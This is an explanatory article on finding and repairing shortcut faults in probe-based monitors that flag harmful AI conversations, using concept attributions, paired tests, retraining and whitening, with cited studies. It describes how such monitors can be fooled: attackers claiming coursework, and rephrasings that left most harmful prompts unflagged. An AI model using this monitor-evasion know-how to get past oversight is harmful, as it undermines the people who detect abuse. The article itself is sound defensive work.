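The developer starts by collecting confirmed false positives, correct flags, and misses. Successful appeals supply some of the false positives, but a random audit gives a more representative sample. Misses are harder to collect because nobody reviews most unflagged conversations. The developer can find them through abuse reports, the company's own testers, and checks on conversations that scored just below the threshold.

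Next, the developer splits every score into contributions, using the same reference case throughout, and averages them by concept within each group. Suppose a monitor flags a conversation when its contributions add up to more than 0.9:

| Concept | Average in 200 false positives | Average in 200 correct flags | Average in 40 misses | False positives where it adds 0.3 or more | Correct flags where it adds 0.3 or more |
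|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-course vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 62% | 4% |
| Direct instructions | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 30% | 91% |
| Exploit code | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 28% | 62% |
| Unnamed remainder | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 18% | 17% |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.65 | | |

Direct instructions contribute to the false positives too, but they contribute far more to the correct flags, so reducing their weight would let attacks through. Course vocabulary (words like "lab", "module" and "exam objective") is common in the false positives and rare in the correct flags. The developer hypothesizes that the monitor treats these words as a sign of an attack. Course vocabulary hardly affects the misses, so they seem to have a different cause and need a separate hypothesis.

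The developer can then search the training data for the words. Suppose they appear in 30% of the harmful examples and 1% of the harmless ones, because someone based many of the harmful examples on walkthroughs of hacking exercises. This difference would explain how the monitor could have learned the shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the monitor uses it.

### Testing the hypothesis on written pairs

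To find out, the developer writes harmless requests that differ only in the suspect wording. One request might begin "For the lab in module 3" and another "For the job on Friday", with both then asking how to check which version of Struts a machine is running. A third, beginning "For the report I mentioned", helps show how much any rewording changes the score. If the course request scores 0.7 higher than the other two on average, and those two differ by only 0.05, the result is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

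Jiao and Anderson used a similar control for their agent monitor. When they altered the description of the tool an agent called, the resulting change in the model's activations separated safe from unsafe cases. When they altered the description of a tool the agent never called in the same way, the separation was near chance, so the alteration alone didn't explain the result.

Real probes can fail such tests badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of prompts from two of the collections, the probes left 83% to 100% of them unflagged. Alarming words also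 caused the probes to flag 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

These probes were easy to mislead because their harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, written in different styles. A company that trains on closely matched harmless requests should do better, but the course example shows how style differences can still get into the data.

### Repairing the data or the probe

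To repair this fault, the developer should retrain the monitor with added examples of both harmless course conversations and harmful requests that use the same vocabulary, so that the words don't predict the label. If the developer adds only the harmless conversations, the monitor may learn that course vocabulary is a sign that a conversation is harmless, and attackers can easily claim to be doing homework.

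The developer then measures the monitor again on cases that played no part in finding or fixing the fault, preferably from courses absent from the training data. The invented results might be:

| New test cases | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 400 harmless course conversations: flagged | 31% | 6% |
| 2,000 other harmless security conversations: flagged | 4% | 4% |
| 150 harmful conversations with course vocabulary: caught | 94% | 90% |
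| 300 other harmful conversations: caught | 80% | 82% |

The repair removed 100 wrong flags from this test and added six misses among the harmful course conversations. Six could be chance, but the developer should read them, because they may reveal a new way for attackers to get past the monitor. An average over all the cases would have hidden these misses. When Jiao and Anderson left their six data collections out of training one at a time, the macro-F1 was 6 points lower on one collection and 36 points lower on another.

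Setting the weight on course vocabulary to zero looks quicker than collecting data, but if the developer then retrains the probe, a correlated concept can take over. Suppose the probe gives course vocabulary a weight of 0.8 and a related concept, exam questions, a weight of 0.1. With only these two concepts and a probe fitted by least squares, the new weight is:

new weight on exam questions = old weight + deleted weight × rise in course vocabulary per unit of exam questions

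If each extra unit of exam questions comes with 0.7 units of course vocabulary, the new weight on exam questions is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. Course vocabulary no longer appears in the list of reasons, but the monitor still flags the same students. A probe fitted by logistic regression behaves similarly, though the formula is only approximate. If the developer doesn't retrain, the weight doesn't change, but related concepts that already had large weights keep them. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a study that found the same pattern, in which reducing one shortcut increased dependence on others.

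Deletion can work when someone finds nearly all the related concepts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested this on a classifier with a deliberate fault. The classifier learned to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The researchers traced its decisions to 67 features from sparse autoencoders, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and deleted those. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

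| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct profession in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| With 55 features deleted, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, with nothing deleted | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Retraining the classifier on the biased data didn't bring the shortcut back, and its answers then matched the person's gender only 52% of the time, close to chance. But training on balanced data worked at least as well, so the laborious inspection is most useful when a developer can't get such data. The inspection also requires features that people can interpret. When the researchers tried the same procedure on the model's individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

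A standard benchmark is meant to measure which dictionary of concepts is best for this job. It trains biased probes, deletes the concepts most associated with the bias, and scores how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the test deleted 500 concepts, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. At the usual setting of ten concepts, this still happened with two of four autoencoders. On artificial data, where the true features are known, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test deleted many concepts. Developers are better off testing a deletion on their own monitor's held-out errors.

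A different repair changes how the probe learns and doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. Developers usually penalise large weights during training. This favours features that vary a lot, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to move the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the penalty as:

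penalty = τ × sum over directions of (vⱼ² ÷ λⱼ)

Here λⱼ is the variance of the activations in direction j, vⱼ is how strongly the probe uses that direction once all directions are on a common scale, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For the same vⱼ, the penalty for using a direction with a variance of 25 is therefore a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using one with a variance of 1. Whitening removes this difference by rescaling the activations so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated.

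Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on artificial data with a shortcut that varied about five times as widely as the real signal. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training cases but only half of test cases. The whitened probe was almost perfectly accurate when there were fewer noise features than training cases, and it still did much better than the ordinary probe when there were more. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks. It can inflate meaningless noise when the number of features is close to the number of cases, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the variances first. The whitened probe is still linear and its score still splits exactly, but whitening offers less protection against a shortcut that doesn't vary much.

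Sometimes the fault is in how the monitor handles a combination of features. Course vocabulary might be harmless with a practice machine and suspicious with a hospital's web address, but a linear probe gives it the same weight in both cases. Oldfield and colleagues built a polynomial probe that can vary the weight, and they trained its extra terms while keeping the linear weights fixed. It was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe for particular kinds of harm on some models. A developer could add such terms without changing the part of the monitor that already works, but would also have to explain them.

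### Shortcuts that don't appear in the list

The fault in the invented example was easy to find because one concept had the right name and a large contribution. If the dictionary had split course vocabulary into twelve concepts that each added 0.05, none would have stood out. Developers can look for such a group of concepts by training a small classifier on all the contributions at once to separate false positives from correct flags.

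A shortcut can also be in the unnamed remainder. If the remainder averages 0.6 in false positives and 0.1 in correct flags, the developer knows that something is wrong but not what. The most useful next step is to read the conversations where the remainder is largest. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the professor-and-nurse experiment with autoencoders trained for a specialised kind of text. Their extra features explained part of a general autoencoder's error, so a more specialised autoencoder may help identify the fault.

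Misleading names are harder to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues found a concept that recognised Italian subjects almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who saw that name in a list of reasons would look for the wrong fault. Names can also be partly right. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that in small artificial models, when two features tended to occur together, the autoencoder mixed some of one into its concept for the other. If harmful training examples often combine course vocabulary with instructions, the "direct instructions" concept may include some of both, and part of the shortcut's effect will then appear under a name that looks like a legitimate reason.

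### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal faults by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo. The classifier learned to tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, even in images with no animal. The researchers explained its decisions with 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, and the resulting heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds.

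The same methods were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When 10% of the training images were mislabelled, the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like the heatmap for the same image from a model trained with the correct label. Similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With the three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong place, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

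In that experiment the shortcut was in plain view. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when people don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

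| Explanation | People not told about possible shortcuts | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

All three explanations made people who hadn't been warned about the shortcut more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who knew about the shortcut and saw scores for named concepts rejected the model, and this method requires someone to list the suspect concept beforehand. None of the methods reliably detected the blur. Heatmaps also caused false alarms, because they often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it.

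These results come from image models, and the study participants had less time than a developer who works on one monitor for months. The results still support starting from confirmed errors, since explanations of images without the planted signal didn't reliably reveal the fault. They also support testing on written pairs, which would expose a false alarm.

### Faults that concepts have revealed in real data

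Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of concepts without anyone listing them in advance, so they might reveal faults that a prepared list would miss. Kantamneni and colleagues found two such faults in existing datasets. One was in a dataset used to train probes to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single concept separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, and the probes read only the last token.

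The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. One concept seemed to detect bad grammar but often didn't match the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Some of those differences may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

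Plain probes also led to both discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation, and another picked out the mislabelled sentences. Concepts still had some advantages. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single concept agreed with the vote considerably more often than the plain probe. Tools for describing concepts already exist, and separate concepts can reveal several faults at once, while a plain probe gives only one combined score.

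Finding suspicious concepts helped more than removing them. On two tasks where concept probes did badly on new kinds of text, the researchers removed concepts that a language model had judged irrelevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on the other, much less than the AUC had fallen on the new text. The remaining concepts were relevant, but they didn't work well on the new text either.

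### Tracing a score back to its source

A list of concepts at the layer where the probe reads doesn't show how the language model arrived at them. To find out, Palit and colleagues trace the probe's score back through the earlier layers. They replace the main nonlinear component of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the component's output using a few features that people can interpret. A computer can then add up the influence on the score along paths that lead back to the first layer.

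Examining the features behind a probe can reveal a shortcut that a sensible-looking score hides. One toxicity probe was trained on paired texts designed to separate toxicity from keywords, but two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One was active on insults about people's intelligence, and the other on swear words and slurs. The most informative feature behind a sentiment probe was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to have recognised the kind of text rather than its sentiment. A feature behind a reasoning probe was active on questions offering two options, such as "formal or casual". It appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and in none of the simple recall prompts, so the probe may partly have learned the format of the questions.

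A developer can use such features to decide which pairs to write next. If a score comes mostly from slur features in the first layer, quoted abuse is an obvious test. But the trace can't show a feature that the transcoder leaves out, and the researchers tried the method on only two small models.

They also measured 35 properties of each trace's shape, such as how much of the influence came from a few features, and used them to predict the probe's accuracy. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with actual accuracy, against 0.08 for predictions from the layer alone. This could help a developer choose a layer, but it doesn't show that the probe is free of shortcuts, because a probe that relied on one slur detector could also be accurate on its test data and have a tidy trace.

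### Simpler ways to find the same fault

A developer could have found the course fault without splitting any scores, by comparing error rates between groups of conversations. The comparison would have shown that the monitor flagged 31% of harmless course conversations but only 4% of other harmless security conversations. This method takes the least work if the conversations already have labels for subject, language, length or type of user. However, it works only for groups that someone thought to record, and it doesn't show what in the conversations caused the errors.

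Looking up the nearest training examples can suggest a repair more directly. For each false positive, software finds the training examples with the most similar activations. If most of them are harmful walkthroughs of hacking exercises, the developer may have found both the fault and its source. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study in which heatmaps helped people no more than the nearest training images did. But activations may be similar only because the examples share a subject, so this method, too, gives the developer a hypothesis to test.

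Word counts are even simpler. Wang and colleagues trained a basic classifier on how often words and pairs of words appeared in each prompt. On test data from the same sources, it was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%, nearly as good as the probes. If such a classifier does that well on a monitor's training data, the data probably contain shortcuts, and the words with the largest weights are the first ones to check.

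The developer should also read the errors. Reading fifty false positives might take an hour, and anyone who reads thirty conversations about labs and modules will notice the pattern. Reading also reveals wrong labels, such as a "false positive" that was really an attack. Concepts are more likely to help with patterns that people overlook, such as a final full stop, or when there are too many errors to read.

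None of these experiments compared the methods on a deployed monitor's errors, but a team could. It could train a copy of its monitor on data with a planted shortcut, give one developer only the errors and another the errors plus the concept totals, and measure how long each takes to find the fault. The team should repeat this with several faults, including some that match no concept in the dictionary.
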